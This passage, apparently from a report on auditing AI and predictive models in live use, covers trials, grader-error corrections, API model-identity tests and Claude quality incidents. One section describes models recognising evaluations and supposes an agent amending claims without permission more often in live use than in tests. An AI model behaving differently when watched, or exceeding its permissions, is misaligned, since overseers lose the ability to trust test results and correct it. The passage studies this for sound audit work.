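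*Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (Chen, Sjoding and Wiens, 2025) describes a way to evaluate models when the holdout group is small. The method also includes the treated patients, weighted by their estimated chance of having the outcome if untreated. On artificial and real data, it picked the best of several models more reliably than using the holdout group alone. The method depends on accurate estimates of that chance, so an auditor should also ask for the figure from the holdout group alone.

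The auditor can use the logs to check how patients were assigned. If the software should hold out 10% of 20,000 patients, the held-out group should contain 2,000, give or take about 85. A group of 1,800 would suggest that somebody has been exempting patients from it, probably the sickest, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

### A full randomised trial

A full trial uses the same principle, but the researchers decide the main outcome, the analysis and the number of participants in advance, and include enough participants to detect a difference that matters. A trial like this gives the strongest evidence that a model changed outcomes.

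In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Man and machine* describes the trial as the first field trial of AI risk assessments in judicial decisions. A judge decided whether arrested people had to pay cash bail. In a random half of about 1,900 hearings, the judge also saw a recommendation from a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment.

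The judge's decisions matched the score's recommendation in 75.5% of hearings when the judge could see it and in 69.9% when the judge could not. So the score had some influence, but the share of wrong decisions did not change. The score alone would have done worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime, mainly because it recommended cash bail for too many people who would have caused no trouble.

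Random assignment also helps with outcomes that nobody sees, in this case how people who had to pay bail would have behaved without it. Two random groups of the same size should contain about the same number of people who would behave well without bail. If the judge releases 500 such people without bail in one group and 480 in the other, the judge must have demanded unnecessary bail from about 20 more people in the second group, although nobody can identify them.

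The main weakness is that the same judge handled both groups. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge who sees a score in only half of all cases may ignore it to stay consistent, and might rely on it more if it came with every case. The trial would then understate the effect of providing scores in every case. Conversely, a judge who sees too many high-risk scores may tire of them. Raji and Liu assume models of how judges respond, so they show that the estimate could be wrong but not by how much.

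Researchers can reduce this problem by randomising judges, wards or hospitals instead of cases, but they then need many more cases, because patients in one ward resemble each other. The usual formula for the increase is

1 + (cases per ward − 1) × correlation within a ward

When a trial randomises whole wards of 500 patients, and outcomes within a ward have a correlation of 0.01, the variance of the estimated effect is about 6 times what it would be if the same patients were randomised individually. A trial with 6,000 patients would then be about as precise as one that randomised 1,000 patients individually.

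### The Swedish mammography trial

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that compared this process with one that used AI to decide whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram and to help them find cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one process or the other. The main outcome was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last screening.

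| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening (recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The difference in recall was statistically significant. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not significant, and the true figure could be anywhere from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI process if they could rule out an increase of 20%, which they narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that the AI process was not much worse on this outcome, but it does not show that AI prevented interval cancers. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports a 44% saving in reading work.

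The improvement in recall also needs careful interpretation. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives group sizes of 53,043 with AI and 52,872 without, from which approximate counts can be calculated. Screening found about 340 cancers with AI and 260 without, while about 82 and 93 interval cancers appeared after screening. The AI process therefore found roughly 75 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Two random groups of this size should have started with about the same number of cancers, so many of the extra ones were probably growing slowly enough for a later screening to catch them, and some might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer earlier can still help, but longer follow-up is needed to show how often it did.

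A hospital that uses the software in 2030 will probably have a newer version than the one in the trial. Chen and Oberst (2025) explain in *Just Trial Once* why a trial of one version doesn't settle the effect of the next. If the new version sends some images to one radiologist that the old version always sent to two, the trial's AI group has no outcomes for such images read by only one radiologist. The effect also depends on how much radiologists trust the software, which may change as they get used to it. Chen and Oberst recommend including at least two versions of different quality in the original trial, so that researchers can test their assumptions about trust and estimate a range for the effect of later versions.

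The hospital can't settle this from its own figures either. If it screens 10,000 women a year, it should expect about 16 interval cancers, but the number could range from about 8 to 24 by chance alone. Once it stops using two readers for every image, it also has nothing to compare that number with. A group of hospitals could keep a small random share of women on standard double reading and pool the results.

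### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

Amsterdam wanted a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 characteristics, which did not include gender, nationality or age.

Before the launch, the city ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had investigators re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city then changed the weights of the model's training cases, and the model's gap between nationalities almost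 disappeared.

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased and that the share that were justified barely changed. The threshold for flagging was probably too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

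The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable, concluding that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The design of the pilot makes this disagreement hard to resolve. Lighthouse Reports explains that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city had no current figures for the old process. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a person reviewing the same applications, but Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* suggests that this person was checking the model's label, in which case the review was not an independent comparison.

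"Inconclusive" may be a fair description of the evidence on bias. Suppose that the model wrongly flagged 88 of 800 women and 72 of 800 men, a rate 22% higher for women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. Sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers would have shown whether the model found more problems than they did. But a few months would probably still have been too short to show whether the model was biased, and the pilot's manager wanted another 12 months.

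The alderman responsible stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not rule out discrimination, and the council agreed the following April. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy. Stopping was reasonable, since a city that wants to investigate people with a new tool should be able to show that the tool works. But the city went back to a process that its own analysis had found biased, and it has repeatedly postponed a promised report on bias among caseworkers.

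### Objections to randomising, and the replies

The most serious objection is that a randomly chosen group loses the benefit of a model that works, as *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) acknowledges. The usual reply, that nobody knows whether the model helps until someone has tested it, is convincing before launch but less so after a successful trial. When there isn't enough help for everyone, a better reply is that some people would go without it anyway. In the trial in *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025), for example, a mental-health centre could contact only a limited number of extra people. The researchers randomly chose who would be eligible, and contacted people at several levels of predicted risk to learn who benefited most.

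The people exposed to a model like Amsterdam's bear the risk. In 2022, the city's advisory council of welfare recipients and their advocates called for an end to the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. Re-examining files without consequences for the people in them, as the city did before the pilot, addresses part of that objection, although it still uses their data.

Trials are also expensive. Chen and colleagues point out that pausing the treatment for everyone instead can leave a whole team without work, whereas a trial keeps the team busy with the group that still receives it. A holdout group can also be small. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) treats its size as a trade-off, because a larger group provides better data for updating the model but leaves more people without the model's help. The paper advises organisations to plan their updates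 before launch.

Sometimes the law requires a person to make the decision. The Wisconsin trial dealt with this by randomising only what the judge saw. If that is impossible, an auditor may be able to compare people just above and just below a decision threshold. When a hospital treats everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, patients at 9.9% and 10.1% are nearly alike, but only the second group gets the treatment, so a difference in their outcomes is probably due to the treatment. An auditor can often make this comparison from existing logs. It provides little information about the effect on patients at 40%, and it fails if doctors adjust the inputs to move a patient above the threshold. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adds that the usual calculation also fails when the hospital keeps changing the threshold in response to earlier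 patients' outcomes.

Rare outcomes are the hardest to compare. The Swedish trial recorded only about 175 interval cancers among more than 100,000 women. It would have needed about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%. Researchers can pool data from several countries or use a more common outcome, such as cancers found at screening, but an improvement can look much larger on the more common outcome, as it did in the Swedish trial.

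## Language models and agents in live use

Often no later event shows whether a written answer was right, whereas a bank eventually learns whether a borrower defaulted. Suppose the invented tax office introduces an assistant that runs on a language model, which writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The assistant answers taxpayers' questions and, as an *agent*, can amend their claims. Two answers to the same question can be worded very differently and both be correct. Another answer can be accurate but omit the deadline that the taxpayer needed to know.

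People also use such systems for very different purposes. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that teachers ask for lesson plans and software developers ask the same model for code, so an average over all uses may not describe its performance well for either group. The auditor has to decide which uses the organisation should answer for. These would probably not include a taxpayer asking the assistant for a poem.

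The office writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that the software places before each user's text. It also connects tools, such as the claims database, and chooses settings such as the *temperature*, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. Changing any of these can change the answers even if the model stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which altered system prompts reached users of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. The supplier can also update the model, sometimes without notice. Ready-made criteria are scarce (the American guidance for banks excludes generative AI), so the auditor usually has to start from the organisation's own rules for what the assistant may say and do.

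### Sampling and grading live output

The auditor grades a sample of real conversations. A simple random sample would contain few of the conversations that matter most, so the auditor divides all the conversations into groups, or strata, and samples each group separately.

| Type of conversation | Conversations in the month | Sampled | Faulty | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 90,000 | 400 | 12 | 3% |
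| Questions about deductions | 9,000 | 300 | 21 | 7% |
| Assistant amended a claim | 1,000 | 300 | 51 | 17% |

A simple random sample of 1,000 would have included only about ten amended claims, too few to reveal that one in six was faulty. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor weights each group by its share of all conversations:

0.90 × 3% + 0.09 × 7% + 0.01 × 17% ≈ 3.5%

The margin of error is about 1.5 points either way. Without the weights, the rate would appear to be 8.4%, because amended claims make up a far larger share of the sample than of the office's normal traffic. The auditor can also stratify by language, model version or server, if the logs record them.

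Graders need a written guide, or each will apply a private idea of a good answer. For the tax assistant, it might contain these questions:

| Question | Where the grader looks |
|---|---|
| Do the rules and figures in the answer match tax law? | The answer and the office's rulebook |
| Does the answer include everything the taxpayer needed? | A list of required points for each topic |
| Did the taxpayer clearly agree before the assistant amended the claim? | The whole conversation |
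| Does the claim on file match what the assistant told the taxpayer? | The claims database |

Some tests of agents rely entirely on checking the database, which gives a definite result however the assistant worded its replies. These checks can show that a task failed but not where it went wrong.

Two people should grade each conversation independently, without first seeing a model's grade, because seeing it tends to pull their own grades towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, a 2026 paper on AI recommendations, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the model grader's verdict.

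Human grading is slow, so many organisations use a second language model to grade instead. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, compared the two methods on an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The study used simulated customers, so real ones might run into different faults. In one batch of conversations, human review found nine recurring problems, and the automated check had caught two of them. In another batch, of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects, but the automated check had passed all 100 conversations.

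In a set of 220 logged conversations, the model grader noted a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of those notes concerned order confirmations or the contents of the cart. The scoring guide had only three categories (intent, brand voice and personalisation), so the grader filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The pass/fail check ignored these scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. An auditor who saw only the pass rate would have blamed the grader for missing faults it had recorded.

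Many of the missed faults were visible only across several messages. For example, a polite order confirmation looks fine on its own, but it is a fault if the customer has mentioned a dairy allergy and has a milky coffee in the cart. Graders therefore need the whole conversation and the record of the agent's actions. Human review also produces false alarms. Another batch yielded 147 suspected issues, and a second check that tried to refute each one confirmed 85.

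### Correcting for the grader's errors

The tax office can't have people grade 1,000 conversations every month, but it can use the first 1,000 to measure a model grader's errors. Suppose that the grader flags 76 of the 84 faulty conversations, a recall of 90%, and clears 870 of the 916 sound ones, a specificity of 95%. The next month, it grades all 100,000 conversations and flags 8%. Some of those flags are real faults and some are false alarms:

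share flagged = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (recall + specificity − 1)

= (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 3.5%

Of every 1,000 conversations, about 35 are faulty. The grader flags 32 of them, along with 48 of the 965 sound ones, so less than half of the flags are real. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen.

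When faults are rare, the corrected fault rate depends mostly on the grader's specificity. Measuring specificity on 916 sound conversations leaves a range of about 2% to 5% for the true fault rate. With only 100, the range would be zero to about 8%, which is nearly useless. The formula can also give impossible answers. In the recommendation paper, the specificity for a film catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. If the grader flags nothing, as happened with the coffee agent's check, no correction can recover the true rate.

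The correction also assumes that the grader makes errors at the same rate as when the office measured them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. It measured the model's errors on 164 pairs of points before applying the correction to 65,704 pairs. None of the 164 pairs came from two human reviewers, so the paper calls its assumption about such pairs plausible but untested.

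The assumption is most likely to fail when the supplier updates the model. Suppose an update cuts the assistant's true fault rate to 2% but also makes its answers longer, which lowers the grader's specificity to 92%. The grader now flags about 9.6% of conversations. With the grader's old error rates, the formula gives a fault rate of more than 5%, so the office would wrongly conclude that the update had made the assistant worse.

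Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real reversal of this kind. He measures a grader's quality as recall + specificity − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Because the formula divides by this number, a low score magnifies every error. In one comparison that used the same error rates for both models, the formula ranked the wrong model higher with high confidence.

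A safer method, PPI++, has people grade a small random sample of the current month's conversations:

estimate = people's rate in the sample + weight × (grader's rate overall − grader's rate in the sample)

If people find faults in 3.5% of the sample, and the grader flags 9% of the sample but only 8% of all conversations, faults are probably slightly more common in the sample than overall. With a weight of 0.4 on that difference, the estimate is 3.5% + 0.4 × (8% − 9%) = 3.1%. The weight shrinks towards zero as the grader's agreement with people falls, so the estimate relies more on the human grades. In Fiedler's simulations, this method performed much better than the older correction, but it needs fresh human grades for every model.

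### Testing whether a service has changed

Many organisations use a supplier's model through an API, an interface that lets their software send text and receive replies. They can't see which model produced a reply, so an auditor may want to know whether the service has changed since the last audit, or whether the supplier is providing the model it claims to.

These questions attracted wide attention in 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou reported in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* that GPT-4 had become much worse between March and June at telling whether a number was prime. Critics, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pointed out that the numbers in the original test were all prime, so a model that had switched from usually answering yes to usually answering no would seem to have lost an ability it might never have had. The two versions were also openly different releases,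 as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. The study is now mainly of historical interest, but the critics' distinction between changed behaviour and lost ability applies to all the newer tests.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the comparison on a firmer statistical footing. The auditor sends the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how often two replies have the same character in the same position:

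distance = agreement within sample A + agreement within sample B − 2 × agreement between A and B

If both samples come from the same model, replies agree about as often between the samples as within them, and the distance is close to zero. If agreement is 30% within each sample but only 24% between them, the distance is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.48 = 0.12. To test whether chance could explain this distance, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two samples many times and counts how often the distance is at least 0.12.

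With ten replies to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked versions of a model 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 *endpoints* (addresses where a provider offers a particular model) for Meta's Llama models. Eleven differed from the version Meta had published. However, the distance from Meta's version was only moderately related to differences in accuracy on programming tasks. A failed test therefore doesn't show that a service's answers are worse, but it is a reason to grade them.

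Newer methods make frequent checks affordable. Some services return the probabilities of the most likely tokens with each reply. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that sends the letter "x", asks for one token back and tracks these probabilities. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Gao's test. Over more than four months, the method found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints. Nobody confirmed them; two providers declined to share details and two did not reply. Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, returned probabilities.

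*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes a method for detecting changes to a model from its replies alone. It looks for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first tokens, because even a tiny change to the model can tip the balance. If an unchanged model picks each token half the time, three requests will return the same token in 25% of cases, so relying on one prompt would cause frequent false alarms. The chance of this happening on five such prompts at once is about 0.1%. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, the researchers found eight lasting changes. One matched a provider's public notice that it had started redirecting requests to a different model.

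Identity tests matter most for models accessed through resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services that research papers had used to access commercial models, and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares replies to special prompts with those of known models. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through all three resellers. The researchers caution that a fingerprint match is evidence of the underlying model's identity but does not prove it. The results cover only the three services tested.

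A provider could also send only one request in ten to a cheaper model. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, published a test for this in October. Honest providers use different temperatures and system prompts, which shift all their replies a little, whereas a substitute model adds a few replies that are very unlike the named model's. The test works in three steps:

1. Run each reply through a copy of the named model and score how surprising it is.
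2. Adjust the assumed temperature until the average reply is about as surprising as expected.
3. Count the replies that remain more than three standard deviations too surprising, and compare the count with a limit set from many honest configurations.

The researchers mixed replies from other models into genuine ones. With 200 requests and a tenth of the replies replaced, the test caught at least 69% of the mixtures in 13 of 16 settings. On each of 26 endpoints that appeared honest, it raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. An adapted version of Gao's test caught none of the mixtures on which the researchers compared the two tests, although its own developers might get better results with it.

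The test almost never detected a substitution when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running on its developer's own platform, and the replies were long. It also flagged one provider, which openly adds its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones, so a positive result does not prove substitution. The auditor needs a copy of the named model, so the test works only for models whose weights are public.

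### The quality faults in Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes in unusual detail three faults that lowered the quality of answers from the company's AI model, Claude, in August and September 2025.

| Fault | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | From 5 August; main fix on 4 September |
| Corrupted output | A wrong setting produced stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 25 August to 2 September |
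| Compiler bug | Software that was supposed to find the likeliest next tokens sometimes dropped the best one | From 25–26 August; fixes on 4 and 12 September |

The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of those requests. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Some had many messages misrouted, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server. Anthropic did not say how many users the other two faults affected.

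Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the results were too noisy. A small fault is hard to see in an average. As a rough calculation, suppose the model normally passes 80% of test questions and misrouted questions fail 20 percentage points more often. If 0.8% of questions go to the wrong servers, the pass rate falls by 0.16 points. To distinguish that from chance, Anthropic would have needed about 500,000 test questions before the fault and as many after it. With 16% of questions misrouted, about 1,250 each before and after would have been enough, but only during that hour. Comparing results by type of server would have needed far fewer questions. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

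A similar episode followed in the spring of 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about Claude Code to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. It reversed this on 7 April, after users objected.
- On 26 March, it introduced a feature to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn, so Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The fix came on 10 April.
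- On 16 April, it added an instruction to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. A broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop on one test, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the instruction. Many staff also used a build of Claude Code that differed from the public one, and two unrelated internal changes made the bug hard to reproduce. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

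In both years, users noticed the problem before Anthropic's evaluations detected it, although the company at first found it hard to tell their complaints from the usual ones. Both accounts come from the company responsible, and the second does not include the number of users affected. In 2026 the API was unaffected, so even a perfect test of model identity would not have detected the problem.

### Recognised tests and private conversations

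Samples from live use matter more as models show more signs of recognising tests, because a good result on a staged test is then weaker evidence about real use. OpenAI reported increased signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised when it was being evaluated, according to the system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

Suppose the tax assistant amends claims without permission in 1% of staged conversations but in 4% of live ones. The model may be responding to signs of a test, or real taxpayers may make more confusing requests than the test's authors did. To find out, the auditor can remove identifying details from a sample of live conversations and replay them in the test environment. If the rate stays near 4%, the requests explain the gap, but if it falls to 1%, the test environment probably explains it.

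A supplier can recognise tests too. Someone who sends the letter "x" every hour and asks for one token is easy to spot, and the supplier could keep giving that customer the old model. Tests are harder to recognise when their prompts resemble ordinary requests, like those in *API-TAIL*.

Privacy is the main obstacle to live samples. Anthropic's internal controls restrict when engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not reported. The company says these controls protected users but also kept engineers from examining the conversations they needed to find the faults of 2025. Replacing names with codes in the logs offers limited protection, because people mention their employers, illnesses and relatives in the text.

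An auditor may be able to read only the conversations that users have reported or agreed to share, and these may not be typical. The organisation can check this by running the model grader over all conversations inside its own systems and giving the auditor only the totals. If the grader flags 8% of the shared conversations and 12% of the rest, an audit of the shared ones alone would underestimate the problem. The organisation still needs a legal basis for this, because the grader processes private text even if nobody reads it.

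### What queries can show, and what fuller access adds

| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How the service answers chosen prompts, and whether its answers have changed | Real users' conversations, and the cause of any change |
| Queries with token probabilities | Smaller changes, at lower cost | The same |
| Queries and a copy of the named model | Whether the answers fit that model | The same |
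| Logs of live use | The fault rate among real users, and the version and settings behind each answer | Causes that nobody logged |
| Code, settings and change history | Why a fault arose and whether the repair addresses it | Whether the live system matches the files, until the auditor checks |

A clear advantage of auditing by queries alone is that the auditor doesn't need the supplier's permission or records, even when the supplier is a frontier developer. A cryptographic proof could strengthen the evidence about which model ran.

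The faults in Claude show how much an auditor's type of access matters. When the routing error affected 0.8% of requests, an outsider who sent 200 separate queries had about a one in five chance of never reaching a wrong server, and would otherwise have seen one or two slightly worse answers. Someone with the logs could have compared the answers from each type of server. The 2026 bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so an outsider who tested Claude Code in short sessions would never have triggered it. An auditor with the logs could have found it, but only by thinking to grade resumed sessions separately.

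## Reaching an audit opinion and deciding when to audit again

An audit may produce a clean sample of alerts, a drift chart, a table of outcomes and a thousand graded conversations. To form an opinion from this evidence, the auditor has to decide which errors matter, how certain the conclusion needs to be, and whether that conclusion is about the model or the controls around it.

### How large an error matters, and to whom

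An error is *material* if it could reasonably change the decisions of people who rely on the opinion. Auditors of company accounts often start from a percentage, such as 5% of pre-tax profit. There is no such convention for models, and a single percentage would work badly because it doesn't show who bears the error. If the invented tax office wrongly charges 10,000 people $20 each, the total is $200,000 and hardly anyone suffers. Wrongly withholding refunds of $4,000 from 50 people adds up to the same amount, but some of them may be unable to pay their rent.

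Before testing, the auditor should set one materiality threshold for the model as a whole and another for any single group. Some errors are material at any size, such as using nationality in a score where the law forbids it. The auditor also adds up the small errors, since several that raise the same people's scores can be material together even if none is material alone.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

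ISAE 3000, the international standard for assurance work other than audits of past financial accounts, distinguishes two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely and states the conclusion positively, such as "The office's monitoring operated effectively." For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less, often mainly interviews and analysis of existing figures, and reports only having found nothing to suggest that the monitoring had failed.

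The standard sets no percentages, but sample sizes for alerts can illustrate the difference between the two levels of assurance. An auditor who checks 59 randomly sampled alerts and finds no failures can be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 5%. With 32 alerts and no failures, that confidence drops to about 80%, which may be enough for a low-stakes model. Readers can easily mistake limited assurance for the stronger kind, so the opinion should state its level of assurance at the start.

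### An opinion on the model or on the controls

An opinion on the model covers particular versions over a past period. An opinion on the controls concerns whether the organisation would notice and fix a failure, so it is often more useful for the months after the audit. In both cases, auditors can use the same four kinds of opinion that financial auditors give.

| Opinion | On the model | On the controls |
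|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | It met the criteria | They would have caught a material failure |
| Qualified | It met them except in a stated respect | They would have, except in a stated respect |
| Adverse | It failed in ways that affect its use generally | They would have missed material failures |
| Disclaimer | There is too little evidence to judge | There is too little evidence to judge |

The same gap in the evidence can lead to different opinions on a model and on the controls around it. If a hospital never recorded outcomes, the auditor cannot judge its model's recall and has to disclaim an opinion on the model. But the missing outcomes also show that the hospital had no way of noticing a fall in recall, which supports an adverse opinion on its controls.

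### A case in which the evidence conflicts

Suppose a hospital uses a model to warn nurses when a patient is about to deteriorate. In the test before launch, recall was about 80% in each of 12 patient groups, and hospital policy requires at least 70% in every group. An auditor reviews the year to June.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Monitoring records | All twelve monthly reports exist, and staff followed up every alert |
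| Input drift | The PSI is below 0.02 for every input |
| Recall, all patients | The model flagged 790 of 1,000 who deteriorated (79%) |
| Recall, kidney patients | The model flagged 33 of 60 who deteriorated (55%) |

The two favourable results at the top don't outweigh the last row, because neither measures recall for kidney patients. The records show that staff followed the monitoring plan, but the plan required only a single recall figure for all patients. The drift figures also cover everyone, and kidney patients are only 5% of admissions. When the auditor recalculates drift for kidney patients alone, the share with a fast heart rate has fallen from 20% to 5%, which gives a PSI of 0.23, above the conventional alarm level of 0.2. Among all patients, the same change lowers the share only from 20% to 19.25%, a PSI of about 0.0004.

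The auditor then considers chance. If true recall for kidney patients were still 80%, a result as low as 33 out of 60 would be extremely unlikely. If it were exactly 70%, the policy's minimum, such a result would occur about 1% of the time. But the auditor looked at 12 groups, and if all of them were at 70%, the chance that at least one would look this bad is roughly

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

So recall has almost certainly fallen, but it is less certain that it has fallen below the minimum.

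Successfully treating flagged patients could also have lowered measured recall, so the auditor checks the patients the model did not flag. Before launch, 12 of about 1,000 unflagged kidney patients deteriorated, compared with 27 of about 1,000 now. Treating flagged patients would not have caused that increase.

According to their files, many kidney patients have started taking a new drug that slows the heart. This may explain why the model misses many who deteriorate, since it relies on a fast heart rate as a warning sign. The model flagged 17 of the 40 patients who deteriorated while taking the drug, compared with 16 of the 20 who deteriorated while not taking it.

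The auditor needs one further test, on cases that played no part in raising the suspicion. By November, the auditor has four more months of outcomes, in which another 20 kidney patients deteriorated and the model flagged 10 of them. If true recall were 70%, a result this low would occur about one time in twenty, and this time the auditor looked at only one group. Together with the files, this result is enough to report a breach. The auditor should have told the hospital about the suspicion as soon as it arose, because nurses could have checked these patients more often while the testing continued.

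The finding might read:

> Hospital policy requires the model to flag at least 70% of deteriorating patients in every group. In the year to June, it flagged 33 of 60 deteriorating kidney patients (a recall of 55%, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 67%), compared with 80% before launch. At the earlier rate, it would have flagged about 15 more. The fall is probably due to a new drug that slows the heart. Monthly reports did not reveal it because they give one figure for all patients. Until a corrected version passes validation, nurses should check kidney patients without relying on the model. The hospital should also report recall for each group every quarter.

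Fifteen patients are only 1.5% of those who deteriorated, but the error is material because each may have gone without urgent treatment and all belong to one group. The auditor would therefore qualify the opinion on the model, with kidney patients as the exception. If some other groups had only a handful of cases, the auditor would have to exclude them from the opinion too. The opinion on the controls should be harsher, because the monthly reports could have hidden the same fall in any of the smaller groups.

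### Fixed dates, triggers and continuous auditing

Audits at fixed intervals are easy to budget for, and the organisation can't avoid one by failing to report a problem, but a failure can go unnoticed until the next audit. If a failure like the hospital's can begin on any day, a yearly audit finds it after six months on average, by which time the model has missed seven or eight extra patients. A second audit each year would halve both the delay and the number of extra missed patients. If such a failure has a one in five chance of occurring in any year and an audit costs $200,000, the second audit would prevent an average of 0.75 missed patients a year, at about $270,000 each, assuming that every audit finds the failure. For a model that picks expense claims, the same money would probably do more good elsewhere.

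Audits can instead follow events that often cause failures, such as retraining, a new population, a supplier's update or an incident. This concentrates spending at times of higher risk, but somebody has to notice the event and tell the auditor. A standard list of triggers would not have helped the hospital either, because the model had not changed and the patients came from the same groups as before. Changes in treatment belong on a hospital's list, but no list will include every event that could cause a failure.

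A draft federal bill on the largest American AI developers combines both approaches. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), outside auditors would assess these companies twice a year and whenever the federal official who oversees them asked.

In *continuous auditing*, auditors use software and live data to test risks and controls throughout the year. Foalem and colleagues distinguish this from continuous monitoring, which managers use to run their own operations. Vadlamani and colleagues argue for ongoing audits that estimate the risk that a system is violating a stated limit. They also ask who audits an AI model that is used to audit another AI model.

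Continuous auditing could have revealed the hospital's problem within months, but no method could have confirmed it in a few weeks, because only about five kidney patients deteriorated each month. Continuous auditing needs a permanent data connection, staff to investigate alarms, and statistical methods that account for repeated testing.

It also threatens the auditor's independence. An auditor who helps choose the alarm thresholds, or decides which alarms to dismiss, will later have to judge those choices. The auditor can reduce this risk by working from a read-only copy of the logs and leaving all responses to management. A separate team can then audit the monitoring. Basing auditors inside the company raises a similar concern. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) describes one such proposal. These auditors would probably see more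 than visitors do, but people who share an office for years can become reluctant to criticise each other.

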